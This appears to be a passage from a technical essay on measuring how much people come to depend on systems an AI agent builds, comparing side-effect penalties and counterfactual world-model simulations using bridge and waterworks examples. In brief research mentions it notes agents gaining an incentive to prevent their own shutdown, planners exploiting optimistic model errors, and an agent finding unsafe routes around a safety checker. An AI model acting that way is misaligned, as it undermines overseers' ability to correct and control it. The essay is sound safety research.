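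The baseline determines when the agent is penalized. The table uses full states, γ_r = 1 and a rollout discount of γ = 0.99 per month. The world model also has to track the number of months of disuse, which is not part of the eight states.

| Baseline | Penalty on building the bridge | Penalty at each step after the path closes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stepwise inaction, without rollouts | 0 | 0 |
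| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 0.35 | 0 |

Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline never produces a penalty, because the bridge is already standing in both futures by the time the path closes. With rollouts, the agent is penalized when it builds the bridge, as it would be under withdrawal analysis. With monthly steps, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.99³⁶, or about 0.35. With daily steps and the same discount factor of 0.99, it would be about 0.000008, so the choice of time step can nearly eliminate the penalty for a loss three years away.

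If the agent has a machine that can reopen the path, it can reach all eight states from any of them, and the penalty is 0 with every baseline. The villagers have no such machine, so if they lose both the agent and the bridge, they are as stranded as before. A more capable agent can undo more of what it has done, so undiscounted relative reachability penalizes it less for the same dependence.

Relative reachability can just as easily penalize a harmless change. Suppose the path always stays open and the agent permanently paints a boulder beside it. If states record location, bridge and boulder colour, the agent loses access to the four states with an unpainted boulder, and the penalty is again 4/8, although nobody has lost anything they need. The measure can detect dependence, but it gives the loss of a river crossing the same weight as the loss of an unpainted boulder.

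*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes a similar criticism with the example of a chemical plant. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste, an agent may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more oxygen. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from human feedback. That would deal with the boulder, but it would deal with the bridge only if people valued the footpath itself. However much they value reaching the market, the penalty over locations stays at zero while the bridge stands. People are unlikely to value the footpath before they have thought about losing the bridge.

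### When the agent is itself the service

Stopping the agent has a different effect if it provides the service directly. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car will crash if the agent does nothing. A stepwise penalty compares two futures, and the car crashes in both, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. Lindner and colleagues point out that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

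If the town's agent had never written a controller and ran the pumps itself, stopping the agent would end the service, so every inaction rollout would also be a removal branch. But the stepwise penalty compares stopping after this week's work with stopping just before it, so it includes only the dependence that one more week creates. In the figures used earlier, the net dependence loss grows by roughly 8 units a week, while each week of service brings the town an extra 20. An agent that weighted the two equally would therefore keep working every week. Once nobody is left who can run the plant, the dependence is complete and stopping a week later does no additional damage, so the weekly penalty falls to zero.

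A better default action would help. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, though they say it is hard to define such defaults in a way that works for every task. For a waterworks, an obvious default is to hand the controls to whoever is on duty. But if the agent hands them over in both futures, the comparison still covers only one week's dependence. Withdrawal analysis avoids this by comparing the world after the agent is removed with one in which it never took over.

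Lindner and colleagues also object to rollouts that stop the agent right after the action under review. An agent that jumps and then does nothing cannot prepare to land, so a harmless jump looks dangerous. They suggest letting the agent follow its current policy instead. A removal branch does this up to the probe date, so the agent gets credit for any precautions it takes before then.

### Future tasks and the open door

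Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a more practical idea, which is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for still being able to carry out other tasks:

β D(s) Σ F(i) V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

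On its own, this reward brings back the Sushi problem, because a future task might involve the dish that the customer is about to eat. The fix is to imagine a second agent that attempts the same task from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit only when both have finished, so N becomes the larger of their two step counts. The real agent then gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

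Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline from the beginning of the task instead of resetting it at every step, and they explain why with an example. An agent has to leave the house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the idle agent in the rollout never closes it. The penalty is the same whether or not the real agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. With a baseline that runs from the start, the vase is intact in the comparison, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

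Maintaining a fallback is like closing the door, because both prevent harm that an earlier action would otherwise cause. In the bridge case, the agent could prevent the whole problem by cutting back the brambles once a year. The stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the agent 0.35 for building the bridge and gives it no credit for cutting the brambles later. With a baseline that runs from the start, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.5 at every step once the path had closed, so it would benefit from clearing the path. Withdrawal analysis uses such a baseline, the never-built world.

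Such a baseline also permits the bad kind of offsetting, in which the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this by giving the agent the task reward in every state where the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also lead it to ignore side effects, and many jobs, such as running a waterworks, are never complete. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

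The experiments were again small. An exact version with a baseline avoided all interference and side effects in four gridworlds. A fifth gridworld, a puzzle with three boxes, needed too much memory for the exact version. An approximate version that used a neural network caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

When a world includes chance events, Krakovna and colleagues argue for comparing futures in which those events turn out the same way. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should not interfere when the visitor is going to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself otherwise. The net dependence loss needs the same pairing of futures.

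### Whose possibilities?

All of these measures describe what the agent could do. Heitzig and Potham make this criticism of reachability and attainable utility, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes it of attainable utility and future tasks. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that another agent may be able to reverse the first agent's side effects. That does not help villagers who have no access to either agent.

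*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) includes other people in the calculation. After the agent finishes its task, others act in the world it leaves behind, and the agent receives an additional reward equal to the expected value of the final state to them, averaged over what they might want. In one version, the reward falls if the agent leaves them worse off than they were at the start but doesn't rise if it leaves them better off. This method removes the agent but leaves its creations in place, so villagers with a working bridge would appear to be doing well.

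Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, identify another gap in reachability. A state may remain reachable only because someone else brings it about. If the agent had replaced the footpath with a ferry that ran when the agent chose, villagers could still get to both banks, but their own decisions would matter less. Yang and colleagues measure this with *empowerment*, which is how much information, in bits, a person's actions carry about future states. They trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions.

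Empowerment does not reveal the villagers' dependence on the bridge while the bridge is standing. A villager who can choose freely between two banks has one bit of empowerment over their location, whether the crossing is a path or a bridge. That value drops to zero only when the bridge is removed. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues described the general problem that empowerment can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and supplies another. Detecting dependence requires measuring what people can do, rather than what the agent can do, but the analyst also has to consider what happens when the system is removed.

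Heitzig and Potham partly address this problem by replacing the best possible policy with a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. In their measure, a person's capability to attain a goal is 1 if they have attained it, and otherwise a discount factor times the expected capability at the next step. They describe the result as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes algorithms for computing or approximating their measure of human power from a given world model.

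Their proposal to make the AI plan for its own failure can be added to any such model. A wrapper around the world model gives the AI a chance of becoming defunct at each step, and they set this chance above 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's own discount factor. If γ is 0.99 per month, the AI would expect to last less than 100 months. But a defunct AI does nothing in this model, so the bridge would remain unless the wrapper also included a chance that the bridge fails.

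Two other recent papers adapt attainable utility preservation to new settings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends it to agents that cannot observe the whole world. The extended version measures how an action changes the expected value of several auxiliary quantities, such as whether the off switch still works. A designer could add whether the town can still run its plant by hand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) allows any scoring function in place of the auxiliary goals, so a designer could use a withdrawal score. It also increases the weight of the penalty after each bad outcome, which would be less useful here because the first bad outcome may be the town losing its water.

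### Deleting the built system

An analyst can adapt reachability to withdrawal analysis by changing the measure's inputs. The following version does this, but nobody appears to have tested it.

1. List the outcomes people need and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. In the bridge case, these are the two banks, with a weight of one half each. The bridge does not belong on the list because it is a means of getting across.
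2. Run the kept world to the probe date and delete the built system from the state. Also delete any event or action in the world model that relies on it or would bring it straight back, such as the agent building another bridge.
3. Allow only policies that people could carry out with their own skills and equipment.
4. For each outcome y, set R(y; y) = 1 and start every other state at 0. Then repeatedly update the other states with R(x; y) = γ_r × max over actions of Σ p(z | x, action) R(z; y), where p is the probability of moving from x to z, until the values stop changing.
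5. Repeat the calculation for people in the never-built world, using that world's own dynamics and its state at the same date.

With w_y for the weights, n for the state of the never-built world and k⁻ for the kept world's state after the deletion, the penalty is

Σ w_y max{0, R_people(n; y) − R_people(k⁻; y)}

If a flood destroyed the bridge after one year, villagers would go back to the footpath and the penalty would be 0. If the flood came after the path had closed, they could reach their own bank but not the other, so the penalty would be ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. These results differ from those of ordinary relative reachability in the cases that ordinary relative reachability got wrong.

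| Case, with γ_r = 1 | Relative reachability over full states | With the bridge deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Path closed for good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Path closed, but the agent can reopen it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Path open, boulder painted for good | 0.5 | 0 |

Discounting can now represent the time people need to recover. If the villagers could clear the path by hand in six months, and γ_r were 0.9 a month, the reachability of the far bank would be 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The penalty would be half of the remaining 0.47, or about 0.23.

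This version also requires much less computation than relative reachability, which compares every state with every other. It needs only the reachability of a short list of outcomes from two starting points. The maximum in step 4 is still optimistic because it assumes that the villagers organise themselves perfectly. An analyst with a reasonable model of their behaviour should use that model instead, as Heitzig and Potham do.

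Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both weighted sums of differences in value between the baseline and the current state. The net dependence loss has the same form. It takes the never-built world as the baseline and the removed world as the current state, and it counts only the value of the town's service over the recovery window. The reachability version is useful when the analyst can list what people must be able to do but cannot put a value on it.

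### Failure as a worst-case disturbance

Control engineers use the word "reachability" for an older method that checks whether a system can always stay in a safe region or return to it. They imagine a contest between a controller, which tries to keep the system safe, and a *disturbance*, which does the most damage it can within stated limits. In its simplest form, the calculation begins with the set F of acceptable states and works backwards:

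W₀ = F

W_(j+1) = the states in F from which some action leads to a state in W_j, whatever the disturbance does

As j increases, states drop out of the set, leaving only those from which people can keep things acceptable indefinitely. To test for dependence, the analyst adds permanent failure of the built system to the list of disturbances and allows it to happen at any step.

In the bridge example, a state is acceptable if a villager can cross the river. A standing bridge with a closed path is acceptable today, but the first step removes it from the set because a bridge failure would leave no crossing. A standing bridge with an open path stays in the set only if somebody can keep the path clear. The builder could therefore pass this test by arranging for the brambles to be cut every year.

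For the waterworks, a state is acceptable if service stays at or above the safety floor of 40 units. In the earlier example, a failure at week 52 cuts service to 60, and a failure at week 260 cuts it to 20. If the level after a failure falls in a straight line between those dates, it passes 40 at week 156. The town has until then, three years after installation, to start rebuilding its manual capacity. After that, a failure could push service below the floor before the town had rebuilt enough capacity to prevent it.

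This method is better than averaging for setting a safety floor, and it covers every possible failure date, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. Work on AI and human welfare has started to use the approach. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* uses similar backward reasoning to rule out actions that could harm the recipient of an AI's care, and uses other objectives only to choose among the remaining actions.

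Reachability analysis gives only a yes or no answer, which is the same for a controller with a 1% chance of failing each year as for one with a 50% chance. The calculation also becomes very large as the number of state variables grows. The result depends heavily on the analyst's list of allowed disturbances. If the list includes all six operators falling ill in the same week, the old waterworks fails the test too. The analyst should therefore test the world in which the controller was never built against the same list, leaving out only the controller's failure, before blaming the controller for a bad result.

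## Simulating the removal in a world model, step by step

A reachability test can show whether people could cope without a system, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose. To estimate the loss, the analyst has to simulate the removal and follow what people do afterwards. The procedure below is constructed from standard simulation methods and the three worlds defined earlier, and its figures are invented.

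### The procedure

1. List everything the action builds or takes over that people may come to rely on. In the town, this might include the dosing software, the pump scheduler, the remote monitoring and a link to the billing system.
2. Draw one set of random events, such as droughts, pump failures and illnesses, for the whole period.
3. Roll the kept world forward from installation to the end of the last recovery window. Save the complete state at each probe date.
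4. For each component and probe date, load the saved state and disable the component. Hold it there, whatever the rest of the model would do to restart it.
5. Let operators, managers, suppliers, customers and other software react until the recovery window ends.
6. Run the never-built world from the installation date with the same random events.
7. Subtract to get the gross removal loss and the net dependence loss. Record the lowest level of service and the number of weeks below the safety floor.
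8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with new random events. Report the average loss for each component and date, its spread, and the share of samples that breach the floor.

Disabling a component in step 4 is different from waiting for it to fail. Suppose the controller usually fails during storms. An analyst who ran thousands of ordinary rollouts and selected the failures would mostly get storms, and might count flood damage as dependence on the controller. An intervention stops the controller in ordinary weather too. If the analyst is worried about storms, they can add one to the branch and the same one to the never-built world.

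The reactions in step 5 also need limits. People in the branch must not prepare for a failure they could not have foreseen. The AI agent may help with repairs only if whatever disabled the component would have left the agent running.

### Why the worlds share their random events

In a *structural causal model*, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for chance and anything else the model leaves out. Such a model can answer questions about what would have happened otherwise in three steps:

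- Infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
- Intervene by replacing the equation for the thing that changes, and leave the others alone.
- Predict the outcome from the altered equations and the same background conditions.

If the town had already run its controller for two years, the engineers could infer from the plant's records that last August was unusually dry, then replace the controller with six operators in the model and run the same dry August again. Before installation there are no such records, so the simulator draws the background conditions itself. This makes the first step, inferring those conditions, trivial, but the simulated worlds must still share them.

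One reason is precision. The variance of the difference between two worlds is

Var(N − R) = Var(N) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(N, R)

so the more closely the worlds move together, the less noise there is in the difference. Suppose a year's service has a standard deviation of 500 units in each world, and the true difference is 400 units. With independent random events, the difference has a standard deviation of 707, and an average over 200 samples has a standard error of 50. If shared events raise the correlation to 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 158, and ten samples are enough for the same precision.

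Independent events also bias the net dependence loss, because negative values count as zero in each sample. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the average loss is about 526 units instead of 400. Even a component whose removal changes nothing would be assigned a loss of 282 units, because one world had better weather than the other.

Modellers usually try to give both runs the same chance events by starting them from the same *seed*, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why this often fails. In their example, a vaccine prevents one person's infection, so the program skips the random draw for that person's incubation time. Every later draw moves up one place, and the next person gets a different random number even though their risk has not changed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic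 agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes how quickly two runs lose their correlation once they first differ. Removal branches are especially prone to this because running a plant by hand involves many chance events that automatic operation does not, such as whether a tired operator notices an alarm.

The remedy that Buffalo and colleagues propose is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

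U = g(seed, event label)

Labelling a random draw "pump 3, week 212" gives the pump the same draw that week in every world, so whether it breaks that week depends only on its condition. The analyst can test the matching with a dummy removal, in which the program makes all the extra draws but leaves the component working. Any difference from the kept world means there is a mistake, but finding no difference does not prove that the matching is right.

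Somebody still has to decide which events count as the same in different worlds, and Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can make this choice. Suppose a veteran operator works a night shift in the never-built world, and an emergency recruit works it in the removed world. If the random draw is tied to the shift, both operators get the same draw, and the recruit's inexperience appears as a higher chance of error. If it is tied to the person, they get separate draws, and the comparison is meaningful only when averaged over many such shifts.

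### When the data cannot identify the background conditions

Unlimited data about each world separately may still not determine the net dependence loss. The following example is adapted from *Counterfactual World Models* (2026). Let the value of service in the never-built world be 100 × U, where U is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In the removed world, the value might be 100 × U or 100 × (1 − U). Both formulas produce the same spread of outcomes, but under the first, removal never causes a loss, while under the second, the average net loss is 25. No survey of towns with and without the controller could tell these cases apart, because no town is ever in both worlds.

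The analyst can still find the range of possible average net losses by taking equal numbers of totals from the two worlds and sorting both lists from best to worst. Pairing the totals in the same order, best with best, gives the lowest average net loss consistent with the data, and pairing them in opposite orders, best with worst, gives the highest. In this example, the range is 0 to 25.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the same problem arises in models that move between a finite number of states. In its example, an action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different action would have given 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the first action was taken and outcome 2 happened. A program could generate the outcomes by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths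 match the probabilities, then picking a random point on it. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point would have given outcome 3 under the other action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have given outcome 4. Both programs produce identical probabilities for each action, so we cannot tell from data which is right.

Oberst and Sontag's solution is to assume a particular mechanism, the *Gumbel-max model*. For each possible outcome j, it draws a random number u_j between 0 and 1 and calculates g_j = −log(−log u_j). The outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

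log p_j + g_j

where p_j is its probability. To ask what would have happened under another action, the analyst draws values of g_j consistent with what did happen, then changes the probabilities while keeping those values. The outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the outcome observed. This rules out outcome 3 in the example, since its probability fell while that of outcome 2 stayed the same.

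The assumption is plausible, but data cannot confirm it. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all the causal models that fit, rather than assuming a single mechanism. In a toy example where two outcomes had ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the counterfactual probability of either could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gave 0.35 and 0.65. They then added two assumptions. The first is that the outcome changes only under the condition above. The second is that seeing one outcome never makes it less likely in the alternative world, and never makes a possible but unseen outcome more likely. Under these assumptions, the counterfactual probabilities were exactly 0.4 and 0.6. Their formulas ran 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method.

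For a system that is already running, there is a simpler method. *Counterfactual World Models* starts from the outcome that occurred and adds the difference that a model predicts between the two actions:

estimate for the other action = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

This let the model explain 86–96% of the variation in true counterfactual outcomes across four simulated physical environments, up from 38–46%, without retraining. The method works when the action and the background conditions affect the outcome separately over a short time. It is unlikely to work for the removal of a waterworks controller, because a drought that barely affects a well-run plant could cripple one with no trained operators.

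### What the model has to track

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simulated hospital treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They deliberately left blood glucose and diabetes out of the model they learned from patient records. A treatment policy based on the model looked better than the doctors' decisions but was much worse, partly because it stopped treatment while patients' glucose was dangerously low. Simulating what would have happened to individual patients did not correct the overall estimate, but it did help identify suspicious cases, the 10% of patients who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy.

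Fallback capacity is easy to omit for a similar reason. While the controller works, the number of trained operators does not affect the water, so tracking it does not improve a model's predictions of water quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that models built around a task may leave out facts that matter for safety. The analyst therefore has to add these facts deliberately.

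| What to track | What to record in the state | What it determines after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator skill | Who can run the plant by hand, and when they last did | How soon manual service starts and how many mistakes people make |
| Old equipment | Which valves, gauges and pumps still work without the controller | How much water people can treat |
| Spare parts and stocks | Quantities, shelf life and delivery times | How long each breakdown lasts |
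| Suppliers | Whether the makers of the old equipment still trade | Whether the town can rebuild the old system |
| Contracts | Notice periods, exclusive deals and access to software | Whether the town may hire somebody else |
| Other systems | Which services use the controller's output, and their own fallbacks | Which failures follow the first one |

These items need starting values and rules for how they change. Skill declines without practice, at rates that studies of real workers can help estimate, and recovers with training. Other systems are the hardest to track because people add them after the installation. In year three, a hospital might start scheduling its dialysis around the controller's pressure forecasts without telling the waterworks. If the hospital is missing from the model, the removal branch will show no disruption there.

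To check whether the model tracks fallback capacity, the analyst can remove the controller in week 4 in one branch and week 260 in another, with the same weather and demand. If both branches show the same recovery, the model either misses a decline in fallback capacity or reflects good evidence that none occurred. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a related fault in learned models called "counterfactual collapse", in which the model predicts plausible futures but fails to distinguish between interventions that have different consequences.

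### Hand-written, learned and language-model simulators

The items in the table are easiest to include in a hand-written simulator, because the modeller can add an equation for each. Its random events can have stable labels, and its equations determine how a drought affects each world. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator can include explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. Hand-written models are weakest at predicting what people will do. For example, an engineer can calculate how fast a tank empties but has to guess when the council would call for help.

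A learned model gets its rules from records and can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down. However, small errors accumulate as the model feeds each prediction into the next. If a model overstated the remaining workforce by an extra 0.5% each week, its estimate after 260 weeks would be about 3.7 times the true number.

Recent tests have found this build-up of errors in many learned models. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) gave eight video generators and world models the same nine rounds of actions. Every model became less consistent as the rounds went on, and most scored below 75% after five or six. One fell from about 90% to 30%, while another, PAN, declined slowly although it did not start with the highest score. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that one model's error was low in the short term but grew exponentially over longer rollouts. These tests involved moving objects and scenes,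 so the numbers do not apply to waterworks, but an accurate forecast for next week is still weak evidence that the forecast for year five will be accurate.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several ways to limit the problem and finds that none eliminates it. One way is to update the simulation with observed evidence from time to time. An analyst can't observe year five in advance, but can repeat the analysis every year from the town's actual condition.

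Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee accurate predictions about interventions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that different models can fit the observed data perfectly and still predict different results from an intervention. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes, as a prediction to test, that models with an explicit causal structure will handle unfamiliar interventions and delayed effects better.

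Language models can also act as simulators, without special equations for contracts or town politics. They do well in tightly structured settings. In *From Word to World* (2025), 91–96% of the action sequences that worked in a language model's simulation of three text-based environments also worked in the real environments. The simulations drifted more in open-ended settings, but in one of these, starting from real search results raised consistency from 56% to nearly 100%.

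The closest existing test to a removal branch concerns software. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) gave language models the code of a running service, a record of its past responses, and one change to the code or its stored data, then asked them to predict the next 40 responses. Most responses were unaffected by the change, so ignoring it gave the right answer 75.7% of the time, but never on the responses that did change. Four language models got 54–62% of the changed responses right when they could see the correct earlier responses, but only 25–33% when they had to continue from their own predictions. They predicted at most 1.2% of the scenarios correctly from beginning to end. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026 and may do better. An analyst should score any removal simulator on the parts of the world that the removal affects.

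A simulation can predict people's individual answers well and still misjudge how an intervention would change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulated and real responses in an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small, older language models matched individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models, but their errors in estimating the intervention's effects were about twice as large. These errors were largest for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Choosing the prompt that made individual answers most realistic usually made the estimated effects less accurate. A realistic simulation of a council meeting is therefore poor evidence that it predicts the council's decision correctly.

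In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 30 simulated social experiments. Their best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the direction of an effect directly, but 0.453 when simulated participants had to act it out. Results were worse when the chain of cause and effect was longer. Zheng and colleagues also show how a model can match each person's overall behaviour and still get the sign of an effect wrong. In their example, two people try to coordinate, and one learns what the other has just done. A real person copies the other's action, but the simulated person does the opposite. Each person still chooses each action half the time, but the information raises coordination from 50% to 100% in reality and cuts it to zero in the simulation. A simulation of towns deciding whether to share water tankers would face the same kind of problem.

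*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) cites a paper with a more optimistic title, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The two papers' findings may be compatible, since predicting a result is easier than reproducing every step that leads to it.

A sensible approach would combine a hand-written model for water, stocks and staffing with learned components where good records exist. Language models could suggest missing dependencies and likely reactions, which people would then check. If language models also play the townspeople, the analyst should vary the prompts and the models used. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that small changes to such simulations may lead to very different outcomes.

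### Rare states and optimistic errors

Most records of a successful system come from periods when it was working. They may include a few short outages, but none in which people tried to run the plant by hand after five years without practice. The model therefore has the least data about the states it must simulate in the removal branch.

There is a theoretical reason to expect errors here. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent capable of many multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and they bound the error in any transition probability P by

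√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a controller with a 1% chance of failing each year, P is about 0.0002 a week. Even with n = 1,000 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.0006, three times the true probability. A highly capable agent could therefore have a model in which the controller never fails.

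Disabling the controller directly avoids having to estimate how often it fails, but the branch still depends on what happens after the removal, and those transitions are just as rare in the data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse robot that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts the route is safe because it has never recorded the forklifts there. Delgrange wants a verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. An analyst could do the same with removal branches that go far beyond the data, and report "no reliable estimate" instead of a small loss.

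Optimisation makes these errors more dangerous. Wang and colleagues note that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. If an AI agent chooses among 50 designs partly by their withdrawal scores, the design it picks may be the one whose removal the model predicts least accurately. The analyst should re-evaluate that design with a separately built model before anyone installs it.

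Running several models and measuring their disagreement also helps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that five models were too few to represent uncertainty over long rollouts and used 100. But 100 models trained on the same records could all omit the hospital's dialysis schedule and show no disagreement.

### Bounds on the loss and their cost

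The analyst can give each uncertain quantity a range instead of a single estimate, then calculate the best and worst results. After removal at week 260, the town's service fell to 20 units and recovered by 1.6 units a week, which gave a net loss of 2,000. If the recovery rate could be anything from 0.8 to 2.4 units a week, the loss over 52 weeks lies between 1,333 and 3,078. If service could also fall to anywhere between 0 and 40 units, the range widens to between 750 and 4,118. In the best case the town never drops below its safety floor of 40 units, while in the worst it spends 50 weeks below it.

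Ranges can also become wider than necessary. Suppose the severity of a drought is uncertain, so the never-built total could be anywhere from 4,800 to 5,200 units, and the removed total is always exactly 2,000 lower. Comparing the two totals under the same drought gives a loss of 2,000. If we instead subtract the ends of the ranges separately, the loss could be anything from 1,600 to 2,400, because we are comparing a mild drought in one world with a severe drought in the other.

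*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates bounds on a policy's value that account for both limited data and an unknown causal mechanism. In one small simulated world, the policy's true value was 333. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, and 241 and 389 with a million. With perfect knowledge of the probabilities, they were still 249 and 387. The remaining gap comes from the unknown mechanism, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot close it.

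Policies chosen with these bounds did better in the worst case when Lally and colleagues tested them on a task called Frozen Lake. Their average worst-case value was 34.6, compared with −4.8 for policies that assumed the Gumbel-max model. The bounds are still somewhat too wide because they can combine probabilities that no single causal model would produce, but Lally and colleagues accept this in exchange for faster calculation.

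An overly cautious check can make a system useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a checker blocked 94% of an AI agent's unsafe actions, yet the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agent often found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study in a narrow setting. Withdrawal analysis could fail in a similar way. If the simulation sets every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once, almost any useful controller fails, and the town may keep an old plant that would also fail under the same assumptions.

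The analyst can limit this drawback by using worst-case bounds only for the safety floor, where a mistake could leave homes without drinking water. For the total loss, an average with a range is more useful. Reporting which uncertainty contributes most to the range also helps. If it is the recovery rate, a day spent running the plant by hand may help more than another month of modelling.

### Counting the branches

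Suppose the AI agent proposes 50 candidate actions, each of which builds ten components. With eight probe dates and 200 samples, the analyst needs

50 × 10 × 8 × 200 = 800,000 removal branches

The other two worlds add far fewer rollouts. The kept world adds 50 × 200 = 10,000. If doing nothing is the alternative to every candidate, the never-built world adds only 200, because all the candidates can share them.

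The analyst can save work by starting each branch from a saved state instead of the installation date. For a given candidate and sample, one kept rollout with eight saved states can supply the starting points for all 80 branches. For example, with probe dates at weeks 4, 13, 26, 52, 104, 156, 208 and 260 and a recovery window of 52 weeks, this cuts the work from 127 million simulated weeks to 45 million.

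Screening components first saves far more work. The analyst could test every component of every candidate at week 260 with only ten samples each, which takes 5,000 branches. If five candidates are still worth considering, and three components of each show a substantial loss, a full analysis of those components needs 5 × 3 × 8 × 200 = 24,000 branches. Power-grid engineers use similar screening to decide which equipment failures to study in detail. Ending most branches once service has recovered reduces the work further, but a few should run to the end to check for relapses.

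The table assumes that one simulated week takes a tenth of a second on one processor and, for the last row, that branches last 25 weeks on average. The totals include the kept and never-built rollouts.

| Approach | Removal branches | Simulated weeks | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start every branch at installation | 800,000 | 127 million | 147 days |
| Start from saved states | 800,000 | 45 million | 52 days |
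| Add screening | 29,000 | 2.0 million | 2.4 days |
| Also stop after recovery | 29,000 | 1.3 million | 1.5 days |

A hand-written model could handle even the first row on a modest cluster. If language models simulated the townspeople, at ten calls per simulated week, the first row would take over a billion calls and the last about 13 million. It would make sense to screen the branches with the hand-written model first and use language models only for those that remain.

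Screening components one at a time can miss cases where two components back each other up, so that losing either is harmless but losing both is not. Ten components make 45 pairs, and testing every pair in full would add 3.6 million branches, so the analyst can test only pairs that share a supplier, a power source or another plausible cause of failure. The latest removal date also may not be the worst, for instance if the town plans to join a neighbour's water supply in year four. The analyst can run a random sample of the discarded branches in full to get some idea of how often the screen is wrong.

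Ten samples are also too few to rule out rare disasters. If none of them breaches the safety floor, the chance of a breach could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 200 samples and no breaches, that limit falls to about 1.5%. The screen should therefore measure how close service comes to the floor in each sample, and keep any component whose removal brings service near it.

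## Evidence from real withdrawals on how removal losses grow

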